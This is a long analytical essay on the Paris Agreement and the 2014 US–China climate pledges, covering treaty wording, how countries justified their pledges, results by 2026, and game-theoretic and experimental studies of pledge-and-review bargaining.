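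Stern gave part of the credit to the early deadline, which the United States had proposed so that other governments, the press and research institutes would have time to compare the plans and put pressure on countries with weak ones. He also said that people from developed and developing countries had told him that when they saw the US–China announcement, they thought "this deal's going to happen". That is a believable account of the mood in late 2014, but the timing of the plans fits the UN calendar better than it fits the announcement. Mbeva and Pauw found that many plans arrived just before 1 October, almost eleven months after the announcement. European leaders had agreed on their target of a 40% cut by 2030 in October 2014, before Obama and Xi met. China's example probably mattered most to other large developing countries, which could no longer point to Beijing as a reason to wait. Neither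 Stern nor Mbeva and Pauw name a government that changed its plan because of the announcement.

The two presidents had more influence on how the treaty would treat different countries. When they met again in Washington in September 2015, they agreed in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) that the treaty should reflect differentiation "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". The American fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), uses the phrase "in a manner appropriate to each individual element". This wording implies that countries' duties could differ in one way for emissions and in another for money, so the treaty would not have to use a single list of countries throughout. The joint statement allows this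 reading but does not require it.

Two other passages of the joint statement closely resemble what the parties adopted in Paris. One called for a reporting system with flexibility for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities", nearly the same wording as Article 13. Another encouraged financial support for poor countries from "other countries willing to do so", an idea repeated in Article 9. China also announced a fund of 20 billion yuan ($3.1 billion) to help other developing countries, without accepting the obligations of a donor. The fund was slightly larger than the $3 billion that the United States had pledged to the UN's Green Climate Fund.

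But an understanding between the two presidents did not bind their allies. In late October, negotiators from all the parties held what Stern called a "very negative, very acrimonious" meeting, at which the developing countries united against much of what the United States wanted. The Like-Minded bloc kept arguing for separate reporting systems until the end of the Paris conference, although China had already endorsed a common one with flexibility. Stern also credited the French hosts and the High Ambition Coalition, a group of rich and poor countries that the European Union and the Marshall Islands helped to build. By his estimate, it grew to well over 100 members. The US–China talks clearly affected the language of differentiation and likely affected confidence in the negotiations, but the agreement would probably have been based on self-chosen targets even without them.

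### What the treaty requires of each country

Article 4.2 contains the central duty. Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive nationally determined contributions (NDCs) that it "intends to achieve", and "shall" pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them. This is an obligation of conduct. A country breaks it by submitting no plan, or by submitting one and doing nothing to carry it out. A country that takes serious measures but still misses its target has not broken it, though it would have under an obligation of result.

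The European Union and the small island states wanted the stronger version, a duty to implement or achieve the plans. The United States, China and India were among the countries that opposed it. The duty would also have been difficult to enforce, because some plans contained only general aims and others depended on foreign money.

The United States had a domestic reason to oppose binding targets, since an agreement containing them would have needed Senate approval, which it had no chance of getting. Obama could join on his own authority if the agreement took the hybrid form New Zealand had proposed, with binding procedures and non-binding targets. The National Security Archive's *The Paris Climate Agreement at 10 Years*, which summarizes declassified State Department records, quotes a strategy document in which American officials were "having trouble controlling EU on expectations for legal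 force". It also notes that the hybrid design let the United States avoid mandatory cuts while drawing China into the system.

A change of one verb nearly undid this arrangement. In earlier drafts of Article 4.4, developed countries "should" continue to take the lead by setting absolute emission targets for their whole economies. The final text, which the French hosts issued on the last afternoon, had "shall" instead, while the sentence on developing countries still had "should". That would have made targets a legal duty for developed countries alone, as Kyoto had, and Obama could not have joined without the Senate's consent. Stern noticed the change while reading a printout.

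The correction took 90 minutes of diplomacy because, as he told Brookings, other countries started to calculate what they could get in return for agreeing to it. The Chinese supported the change, and the secretariat declared the word a typographical error. Article 4.4 is therefore a recommendation. Under it, developing countries should keep strengthening their efforts and are encouraged to move toward economy-wide targets over time.

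Under Article 4.3, each country's new plan "will represent a progression" beyond its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". The word "will" is weaker than "shall" but stronger than "should". A country can meet this expectation with a higher number or a more demanding kind of target, such as an absolute cut in emissions instead of a goal for emissions per unit of output. The agreement does not specify who decides whether a new plan goes further, so in practice each country decides for itself.

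Many developing countries had supported the idea as a way to keep rich countries from offering less than they had under Kyoto. Brazil proposed that all countries move step by step toward stricter types of target, and in the final agreement the expectation applies to everyone. A country may also adjust its plan between rounds, with the aim of making it more ambitious. The plans are in a public registry outside the treaty. The United States, Canada and New Zealand wanted this so that countries could update their plans quickly, but others worried that it would make the plans easier to weaken.

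Under Article 14, the parties hold a global stocktake every five years from 2023 to assess their collective progress "in the light of equity and the best available science". The result should inform their next plans, but each country decides how to respond. The stocktake adds up the countries' efforts, as Xie had suggested after the Beijing announcement, but does not make any particular country responsible for the shortfall.

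From the beginning, the plans fell short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national policies, estimated in 2015 that carrying out the plans in full, followed by similar efforts after 2030, would limit warming to about 2.7°C by 2100. Stern called the improvement on an earlier estimate of 3.6°C a "big, big move", but the earlier estimate was based only on existing policies, while the new one depended on governments keeping their promises.

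Article 15 sets up a committee of experts to help countries carry out the agreement and to promote compliance. It must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. Kyoto's compliance committee had an enforcement branch, and both developed and developing countries wanted to avoid another one.

### Reporting, money and undefined categories

Because the targets were not binding, the duty to report became more important. Under Article 13, every party must submit an inventory of its emissions every two years, along with the information needed to track progress toward its plan. Technical experts review these reports, and each country then discusses its progress with the other parties. This common system replaces the separate ones for developed and developing countries, but allows flexibility for developing countries that need it.

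The Australian economist Stephen Howes thought admirers of the agreement exaggerated the change. *How undifferentiated is the Paris Agreement?* (Devpolicy, 2016) disputed the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky's claim that Paris "completely abandons" the division between Annex I and other countries. Howes pointed out that the decision accompanying the agreement could make visits by reviewers optional for developing countries, although they are a standard part of reviewing developed ones. He expected developing countries to use such provisions to argue for separate rules. The system could therefore become two-tiered again in practice, but Bodansky was right about the text, because flexibility based on capacity does not depend on the 1992 lists.

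The division between developed and developing countries survived most clearly in finance. Under Article 9, developed countries "shall" provide money to developing ones, while the agreement only encourages other countries to contribute voluntarily. The United States could accept this binding language because it continued existing obligations under the 1992 convention. Developed countries must also report on their support every two years, while other donors face lighter requirements. In the accompanying decision, countries agreed to set a new collective goal before 2025 of at least $100 billion a year.

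Yet the agreement does not define "developed" or "developing". Turkey and the former communist countries tried in Paris to be classed as developing, which might have brought them benefits. Qatar, which has some of the world's highest incomes and emissions per person, called itself a developing country in its plan. Howes suggested judging a country's status by whether it offered an absolute emission target, which Article 4.4 asks of developed countries. South Korea and Mexico, both OECD members, did not, and neither did Singapore. The test is imperfect because Article 4.4 is only a recommendation, so a developed country could also decline to set such a target. Still, Howes had good reason to worry that a country could call itself developing indefinitely. *Equity & Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (Rajamani, 2016) lists the definition of the two groups among the questions left for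 later negotiations.

### How countries justified their plans

Mbeva and Pauw studied all 159 self-chosen plans submitted before the Paris Agreement to see how far they reflected responsibility and capability. They divided the plans into 15 from Annex I parties, with the European Union counting as one, 79 from least developed countries and small island states, and 65 from a middle group that included China, India and Brazil. They examined what countries wrote about fairness, adaptation and finance, but did not test whether the emission targets were fair.

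Responsibility for past emissions played a surprisingly small part in the plans. Although 94% of them had a section on fairness (those of the United States and China were among the exceptions), more than half of the countries in each group did not mention historical responsibility. Only a third of the Annex I parties (Canada, Monaco, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey) gave a figure for their own past emissions, and all of these except Canada had low historical emissions compared with other Annex I parties. The study is inconsistent about whether China's plan mentioned historical responsibility.

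Countries tended to choose arguments that suited them. In the middle group, 47% gave their current emissions per person in the fairness section, compared with 30% of Annex I parties and 28% of the poorest and smallest countries. A third of the Annex I parties cited the high cost of further cuts.

Differences in capability were easier to see. Of the least developed countries and small island states, 55% made part of their planned action on emissions conditional on international finance, and another 22% made all of it conditional. More than half of the middle group also made part of their plans conditional on this finance. The few Annex I parties that mentioned it set no target for what they would provide.

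Mbeva and Pauw point out that the assumptions behind any calculation of fair emission targets determine the result, and that some countries will always contest them. They cite a review by civil society organizations that gave equal weight to past emissions and the ability to pay, and found that developed countries' targets fell well short of their fair shares. Climate Action Tracker rated China, the European Union, India and the United States "medium", with China the most ambitious of the four and the United States the least. Both assessments suggest that rich countries with large past emissions had not chosen correspondingly ambitious targets.

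The Paris Agreement ended the binary division for emission targets, because every country had to have a plan and no list determined what was in it. The agreement blurred the division in reporting but kept it in binding language on finance. Finance also became more important to the emission targets themselves, and part of the old dispute over who should cut emissions became a dispute over who should pay for the cuts. Of the 159 plans, 60% included cuts that depended at least partly on international support.

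## What became of the pledges by 2026

The figures available by late 2026 are enough to judge the targets that Obama and Xi announced in Beijing. The United States missed its target by a wide margin. China reached its energy target about five years early, and its carbon dioxide emissions have more or less stopped growing, although it is too soon to call that a peak.

| Target of 2014 | Latest figure | Result | Main causes |
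| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US net emissions 26–28% below 2005 in 2025 | 18% below | Missed by 8–10 percentage points | Cheap gas and renewables cut coal use; federal policy added little in time |
| Around 20% of China's primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | 21.7% in 2025 | Met early | Industrial policy, then falling costs |
| China's carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 | Roughly flat since 2024 | Undecided, possibly early | Clean power and a property slump |

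### The American target

Gaffney and King (2026), of the research firm Rhodium Group, estimate in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* that US net emissions in 2025 were 18% below their 2005 level of about 6.5 billion tonnes. The easier end of the target was a 26% cut, so the country emitted about 520 million tonnes more than the target allowed. The estimate is preliminary, but a revision is unlikely to close a gap of eight percentage points.

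US emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025. A cold winter increased demand for heating, and higher gas prices led power companies to burn more coal while data centers and other large users needed more electricity. Gaffney and King found that the Trump administration's policies had hardly affected the total yet. Without that year's rise, the United States would have ended at about 20% below 2005 levels, still well short of its pledge. Gaffney and King's annual growth rates imply that it came closest in 2020, at roughly 22% below, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy.

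Obama had relied on the Clean Power Plan, which never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. By then power plants were already emitting over 30% less than in 2005, a cut that the EPA had proposed in 2014 to reach by 2030. Cheap shale gas caused much of the cut, along with cheaper wind and solar power, federal tax credits and state rules. Gaffney and King report that coal generation has fallen by 64% since 2007. The power sector, the only one for which Obama had a detailed plan, thus made the cuts he wanted without it, while emissions from transport, now the largest source, changed much less.

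Federal policy will affect emissions more in the years ahead. In 2024 Rhodium projected that emissions would be 38–56% below the 2005 level by 2035. A year later, after Congress had cut the clean-energy tax credits and the administration had begun to repeal climate rules, the projection was 26–35%. *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026) projects cuts of 26–29% by 2030 under current policy. The country would then reach its 2025 target about five years late and miss the 50–52% cut that President Joe Biden had promised for 2030.

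The United States may never officially report the result. The EPA would normally publish its final figures for 2025 in spring 2027, but it released its inventory for 2023 only after a freedom-of-information request. Gaffney and King warn that there may be no more inventories under this administration.

### The Chinese targets

Non-fossil sources supplied about 11% of China's energy when Xi made the pledge. They supplied 19.8% in 2024, according to planning agency figures in CGTN's *China speeds up green transition with clean energy gains* (2025), and 21.7% in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026).

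Reaching 20% took far more construction than the 800–1,000 gigawatts that the White House had expected. China had about 120 gigawatts of wind and solar power at the time and 1,840 by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Wind and solar alone therefore grew by well over 1,600 gigawatts. The share did not rise further partly because energy use also grew, by 24% between 2020 and 2025. Non-fossil supply grew by 10.9% a year over the same period, faster than the 8% that Wang and colleagues had thought the target would require.

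Economic growth made this target harder to reach, so policy and technology have to explain the result. REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026) credits industrial policy, infrastructure and large-scale deployment. Falling costs also helped, but the same policy partly caused them, because state-supported Chinese factories did much to make solar panels cheap worldwide.

It is harder to say whether China's emissions have peaked. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, estimated in November 2025 that the country's carbon dioxide emissions had been flat or falling for 18 months. That month the Global Carbon Project projected a 0.4% rise for 2025, with a margin of error wide enough to include a fall. Preliminary figures from the UN Environment Programme, reported in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), also show a slight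 rise in 2025, but they cover greenhouse gases in general.

All three estimates are close to zero growth, but there are reasons for caution. China's emissions also stalled between 2014 and 2016 and then rose again. The statistics bureau says coal use grew by 3.5% a year between 2020 and 2025, though its own totals and shares imply a rise of about 2.4% a year in energy terms. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 25 June 2026* (2026) noted that power generation from fossil fuels was 2.1% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier because the wind was weak. Emissions could still rise or fall depending on the weather.

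Part of the slowdown comes from the collapse of the property market. Real estate investment fell 17.2% in 2025 and new construction fell 20.4%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. Fewer new buildings mean less steel and cement, two of the country's largest industrial sources of carbon dioxide. If construction recovered, some of these emissions would return.

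The Global Carbon Project puts China's emissions in 2024 at a little over 12 billion tonnes, more than 20% above their 2014 level. That is close to Levi's highest figure for the peak. China may have kept its promise early and still emitted more on the way than many people expected.

### Three American exits

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. No party could give notice in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the exit became final on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The three-year wait no longer applied, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

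Because Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, each of his successors could reverse the decision alone. Biden set a 2035 target of cutting emissions at least 61% below the 2005 level, and Trump abandoned it when he took office about a month later.

On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved and no country had ever left. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027 and was still a party in October 2026. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) describes the administration as "working to remove" the country from UN climate work.

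This exit would be harder to reverse. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough to rejoin. If it is not, the president would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### What China did when the Americans left

The two governments had announced parallel action, so an American failure gave China no formal reason to drop its own targets, and China kept them. In September 2020, while the first US withdrawal was under way, Xi told the UN that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would be carbon neutral before 2060. Three months later he raised the target for non-fossil energy to about 25% by 2030.

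Much the same happened the second time. In September 2025, eight months after Trump's new order, Xi announced that China would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. This was a more demanding kind of target, China's first for an absolute cut and its first to cover all greenhouse gases. But Xi did not say when emissions would peak or how high, so the size of the promised cut is uncertain. Analysts thought China could easily achieve the 7% cut, according to The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

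S&P Global reported that the energy plan Beijing issued in June 2026 keeps the 25% goal and calls for coal and oil use to peak by 2030. China could have chosen more ambitious goals. For example, it aims for wind and solar to make up more than half of its generating capacity by 2030. In ESG Today's *China Unveils Goal to Grow Non-Fossil Energy to 50% of Power Generation*, Myllyvirta calculated that this would take about 170 gigawatts of new capacity a year, but China added more than 430 in 2025.

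China neither retaliated nor tried to make up for the emissions cuts the United States did not make. Its policy had domestic reasons from the start, and it now also has a large clean-energy export industry to support. Because those reasons did not depend on American policy, the episode is weak evidence of what China would do if its rival abandoned a bargain that required sacrifices from China.

### Late and weak plans

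The other parties have had two more rounds of pledges since Paris, the first due in 2020. By the end of that year, 75 parties, which accounted for about 30% of global emissions, had submitted new or updated plans to the UN climate secretariat. The pandemic had delayed the annual conference, and most of the large emitters submitted their plans in 2021. Brazil kept the same percentage target but applied it to a higher estimate of its 2005 emissions, which allowed it to emit more than under its earlier plan. This was the opposite of progression, but nobody had the authority to reject the plan.

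The second round of pledges was due in February 2025, and the secretariat then asked for the plans by September. By 30 September only 60 parties, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025). According to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025), these included ten members of the G20 group of large economies, but none had strengthened its target for 2030. The new plans of Russia and Turkey appeared less ambitious than their existing policies, so both countries could meet their targets without doing anything new.

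Participation improved over the following year. By the end of August 2026, the secretariat had 127 new plans covering 154 parties. *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, summarizes the secretariat's assessment. If countries carry out the plans, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below 2019 levels, or 9% below if the poorer countries also get the support that parts of their plans depend on.

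UNEP calculates on a different basis and expects cuts of 11–15% from the 2025 level by 2035. A good chance of staying below 2°C would take a 24% cut, and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it would take 45% (UNEP executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before, and UNEP considers it too early to say that they have peaked.

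### Warming projections before Paris and now

The projections below are for warming by 2100, in degrees Celsius. The 2015 projections come from Climate Action Tracker and the rest from UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Reports.

| Projection made in | If current policies continue | If countries carry out their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 2.6–2.8 |
| 2025 | 2.8 | 2.3–2.5 |
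| 2026 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The two groups calculate warming differently. UNEP gives the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, which is higher than a central estimate for the same emissions. Despite this difference, projected warming under current policies has clearly fallen, by most of a degree since 2015, while projected warming under the pledges has hardly changed. Governments have brought their policies closer to what they promised in Paris, but their newer promises have added little.

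Some of the year-to-year changes have nothing to do with climate action. A third of the improvement in 2025 came from changes in UNEP's method. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), UNEP attributes the worse outlook under the pledges in 2026 to the American withdrawal and new estimates of past emissions. The withdrawal also narrowed the gap between what countries promise and what they do, but only because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge and used current American policies instead. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that countries otherwise made little progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

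Many governments also have targets for reaching net-zero emissions around the middle of the century. UNEP estimates that warming would be about 2.1°C if they met all of these as well. Most of those deadlines are decades away, and the politicians who set them will be out of office by then.

### Did the agreement change what countries did?

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. At the earlier rate, they would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher in 2025. On this reading, pledge and review slowed the growth in emissions.

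Sceptics would say that governments pledged what they expected to happen anyway, and the 2014 targets partly support this. American power plants cut their emissions more because of cheap gas than because of the rules Obama had promised, and China chose goals that suited its own economic plans. Solar power also grew far beyond anything in the pledges. Between 2013 and 2025 the world added seven times as much solar capacity as forecasters had expected in 2015, according to UNEP findings reported by Xinhua. The American government is now hostile to renewables, but Ben King of Rhodium argues in WTTW News' *US Carbon Pollution Rose in 2025* (2026) that they are cheap enough to compete in many places.

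But what would have happened anyway still depended partly on policy. UNEP found that of 69 large falls in emissions between 2000 and 2020, 63 came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy. This suggests that policy matters, though the count includes only large falls and so doesn't show how many policies were not followed by one. Rhodium's lower projections for the United States after the repeals of 2025 also suggest that policy matters. Both findings are about national policy, however, and many of the 69 falls came before the Paris Agreement.

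Crediting the agreement itself would require cases in which a government did something it would not have done without its pledge or the review. The American withdrawals cannot settle this, because the government that left the agreement also wanted to repeal the policies. The global stocktake of 2023 was a better test, and it had little visible effect on the largest emitters. It found that countries were off course and called on them to do more, but two years later none of the ten G20 members with new plans had strengthened its target for 2030.

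There is better evidence from Europe that the Paris Agreement affected policy. The European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut to 55% in time for the 2020 round of pledges, then rewrote its energy and carbon-pricing laws to match. European politics was already moving in that direction, so the agreement may have done little more than set the date. Its influence is clearer in Germany, where the Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the country's climate law did too little after 2030. The court used the agreement's temperature goal to interpret the government's duties under the constitution. Within months, parliament had raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65%.

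In this case the agreement changed a national target, but through a court ruling that the government had to obey. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has faced a comparable ruling.

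## What models and laboratory games say about self-chosen pledges

The results since 2015 don't show how much self-chosen targets contributed. Economists have also studied such targets by building mathematical models of countries that pursue their own interests under different rules, and by paying volunteers to play games with a similar structure. Both methods leave out most of what governments care about, but they let researchers change one rule and keep everything else the same.

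### A worked example

Suppose that countries A and B can each make an effort q to reduce a shared danger, and that each unit of effort is worth 1 to each country, whoever makes it. Economists call this an additive public good, because the efforts add up and neither country can keep the benefit to itself. The cost of an effort q is q²/2 for A and q² for B, so each further unit costs more than the one before, and the same effort costs B twice as much as A.

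A country acting alone stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than the 1 it gains. A stops at 1 and B at 0.5. Their total effort is 1.5, so after costs A gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and B gets 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. Both do too little because neither considers how its effort benefits the other.

A now proposes that they make the same effort. At any common level q, B receives 2q − q², which is never more than 1. B already has 1.25, so it would lose from every equal rule and refuses them all. A would gain from many of these rules and may mistake B's refusal for bad faith.

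An unequal deal can satisfy both. If A raises its effort to 1.5 and B to 0.75, A receives 1.125 and B about 1.69.

| Arrangement | A's effort | B's effort | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| The equal rule that suits B best | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reciprocal unequal deal | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.69 |
| A slips back to its old effort | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
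| B slips back to its old effort | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.75 |

Each country would do even better by breaking its promise while the other kept its own. The country that kept its promise would then be worse off than if they had never made a deal.

Suppose that A and B choose their own targets, as under self-differentiation. If neither choice affects the other, A chooses 1 and B chooses 0.5. These targets are unequal, but they leave both countries where they started. Unequal targets can end the impasse over equal rules, but the gain comes from reciprocity, when A does more because B does more. The 2014 Beijing targets were also unequal, but apparently not reciprocal.

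Whether a deal counts as equal also depends on what is measured. At efforts of 1.5 and 0.75, cutting one more unit of pollution would cost either country 1.5. Both would reach these levels if they charged their companies 1.5 per unit of pollution, because companies would cut pollution as long as that was cheaper than paying. The deal therefore requires different efforts but the same price, and B, which refuses every equal cut, could accept this one. Real countries might still disagree about an equal price, since one with low past emissions could argue that it deserved a lower one.

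### Two experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether reviewing pledges makes people contribute more. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, to keep or contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

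A group had only 25 cheap chips, so it could not reduce the danger without using red ones. Even above the threshold, a red chip cost its owner €1 and was worth only €0.45 to that person, although it was worth €2.25 to the group. Each student would go home with €24, including a fixed €19, if everyone gave everything, and with €14.50 if nobody gave anything.

The groups first set a collective target, and then each member announced a pledge. Neither was binding. Members contributed in two rounds and could see what the others had done. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another, either before contributing, between the two rounds or at the end. They used the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient, and the grades did not affect anyone's money.

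In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. The prospect of grades raised targets and pledges more clearly than contributions. Even in the best version, with grading at the end, the average risk of catastrophe was 62%, compared with 84% without grades. Contributions were 19% higher in that version than without grades, but with only ten groups in each, the difference could have been chance (P = 0.112).

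The grades show why pledges may not count for much in a review. Students who graded before anyone had contributed rewarded high pledges, because they had nothing else to judge. Those who graded between the rounds ignored the pledges and judged only contributions. When grading came at the end, a student with a high pledge got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same amount but promised less. In this version, students also graded themselves more kindly than their peers did, with an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6, where lower is better.

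A few uncooperative members could cause a group to fail. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first round as a free rider. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six groups that made catastrophe certain had an average of 1.66 each. Members who had been willing to contribute gave less when they saw someone else giving little.

These conditions were more favorable to pledge and review than those of real climate talks. All players had the same means, everyone could see exactly what the others gave, and the players pledged in the same unit, which Obama and Xi did not. On the other hand, the students played for real money only once, so they could not build up trust over several rounds of pledges.

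In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared self-chosen pledges with other kinds of agreement. They recruited 500 participants in Munich, who negotiated in groups of four over how much to invest in a shared project. In the main experiment, members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. In some groups, each member chose their own commitment, as in Paris. Other groups had to agree unanimously on a separate commitment for each member, much as negotiators tried to do for Kyoto. In the remaining groups, each member proposed a single minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became the commitment of all who took part.

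The table shows average investment as a share of the level that would have been best for the group.

| What the group negotiated | Commitments enforced | Commitments not enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| Separate figures agreed by everyone | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

The single minimum without enforcement did better than individual commitments with enforcement. It works because the rule is reciprocal. The member with the lowest proposal can raise everyone's commitment by raising that proposal, and nobody has to invest more than they proposed. Members who choose their own figures have no such influence over the others. Only 43% of the groups that needed separate figures reached an agreement, although those that did committed to 87% of the best level on average.

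Nearly equal shares joined the talks under the single minimum (82%) and under individual commitments (83%), so participation did not explain the difference. But every member of these groups stood to gain from equal investment, since even those who benefited least got back 1.6 units when all four invested one unit each. Country B in the worked example loses from equal effort, so the experiment does not show that a country in its position would accept a uniform rule.

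A uniform price would solve B's problem, though. If A and B negotiated a common price under the lowest-proposal rule, A would want 1.5 and B would want 3. The lower figure would bind both, producing the unequal deal of 1.5 and 0.75. This works only if there is a unit in which both sides would accept equal duties, and the United States and China did not have one in the 1990s.

### Why shallow pledges attract more countries

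*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020), by the University of Oslo economist Bård Harstad, compares self-chosen pledges ("pledge and review") with conventional bargaining, in which each country makes its cuts conditional on the others' cuts. In Harstad's model, self-chosen pledges are weak but may still achieve more in total. Conventional bargaining leads countries to give everyone's interests equal weight, whereas under pledge and review a country gives each other member's payoff only a fraction w of the weight it gives its own.

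The fraction w is above zero because other countries can delay an agreement if they find a pledge too low. No country knows exactly how long the others will wait, so each has reason to pledge somewhat more than pure self-interest would suggest. Harstad finds that w is below one half under reasonable assumptions.

In an agreement with n members, each promises to do more than it would have done alone by the amount

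w × (n − 1) × α/β,

where α is what a unit of another country's effort is worth to it and β measures how steeply its own costs rise. A smaller w makes every pledge shallower. Harstad's countries have the same costs, but the idea carries over to A and B, who would choose efforts of 1 + w and (1 + w)/2. With w at one half, this produces the unequal deal of the worked example. With w at one tenth, the efforts are only 1.1 and 0.55. A's gain over acting alone then falls from 0.125 to 0.045, and B's falls from about 0.44 to 0.10.

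The result changes when countries can decide whether to join. By joining, a country gets the other members to take its interests into account, but it also has to do more itself. The deeper the commitments, the more attractive it is to stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. Harstad calculates that membership stops growing at 1 + 2/w, rounded down. Conventional bargaining, where w equals 1, can therefore sustain only three members. The limit rises to 21 when w is one tenth, and a w of about 1/97 would be enough for the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement.

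Each member's pledge stays the same as membership grows, because the weight it gives each partner (w) falls as the number of partners (n − 1) rises, and w × (n − 1) equals 2 in all these cases. Total effort is therefore seven times as large with 21 members as with three. Pledge and review makes countries worse off if they have no choice about joining, but it can make them better off if they do.

Kyoto set targets for 37 countries, far more than three. Harstad deals with this by assuming that some countries take part whatever the method, for example because European Union members cannot easily opt out. In his illustration, this core group prefers conventional bargaining when it has 37 members and pledge and review, the Paris method, when it has 28 or fewer. After Kyoto's first round, several countries refused targets and emerging economies became more important. Both changes favored the Paris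 method. But Harstad built the model to account for known differences between the two agreements, so the fact that it does is not independent evidence for it.

Other results are mixed. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021) used a related model and also found a larger coalition under the Paris method. But in a large set of the economies it considered, the Kyoto method left some countries better off than the Paris method did, and none worse off. When volunteers played a simplified version of Harstad's game in a laboratory, pledge and review raised efficiency even in conditions where his theory predicted no improvement, probably because people willing to cooperate could test their partners without risk.

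Harstad's argument about participation offers little support for using self-chosen pledges between two countries. In his model, conventional bargaining can already keep three countries in an agreement, so shallow pledges add no members when only two could join. Under his formula, two identical countries with a w of one tenth get only 19% of the gain from conventional bargaining. Shallow pledges could still help a bilateral deal if it later attracted other countries, or if either government refused to bargain over its own policy at all.

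Shallow pledges are also easier to keep, and this second advantage does carry over. Under the deal of 1.5 and 0.75, A can gain 0.125 by cheating. Under pledges of 1.1 and 0.55, it can gain only 0.005, a twenty-fifth as much, while its benefit from the agreement falls to a little over a third of what it was. A country that expects cheating to end the agreement is therefore more likely to keep the smaller promise.

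### The case for starting small

Defenders of the Paris method do not claim that the initial pledges were sufficient. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, say that the agreement accomplishes little by itself but makes progress possible where it had been blocked. They expect most of the pressure to come from within countries, where campaigners and businesses can hold a government to its own pledge. The models above leave out this domestic pressure because they treat each country as a single actor with fixed interests. The German court ruling of 2021 is close to the kind of pressure Keohane and Oppenheimer expected.

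They also warn that the method could fail if countries settle into a "low-level equilibrium", in which some governments pretend to cut emissions and rich countries pretend to pay them for it. To avoid this, governments would have to renew and strengthen their pledges regularly and let others see whether they kept them. The most committed countries might also have to punish those that broke their pledges.

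Cheating is hard to punish when an agreement provides a public good. A country can withdraw trade benefits from only the cheater, but if it retaliates by emitting more carbon dioxide, it harms everyone, including itself. This is less of a problem between two large powers, because the cheater is the only other party to the deal and bears much of the harm.

The argument from learning starts from another weakness of the models, their assumption that countries know what their efforts will cost. Sabel and Victor, in a paper for the Stanley Foundation, an American policy institute, call for more flexibility and experimentation in climate diplomacy. They suggest that the United States, China and the European Union volunteer their own policies for the first reviews, outside the UN process, to show that a serious review need not be threatening. Governments could then find out which policies work.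 Without institutions for this kind of learning, Sabel and Victor warn, Paris could have as little effect as earlier climate agreements.

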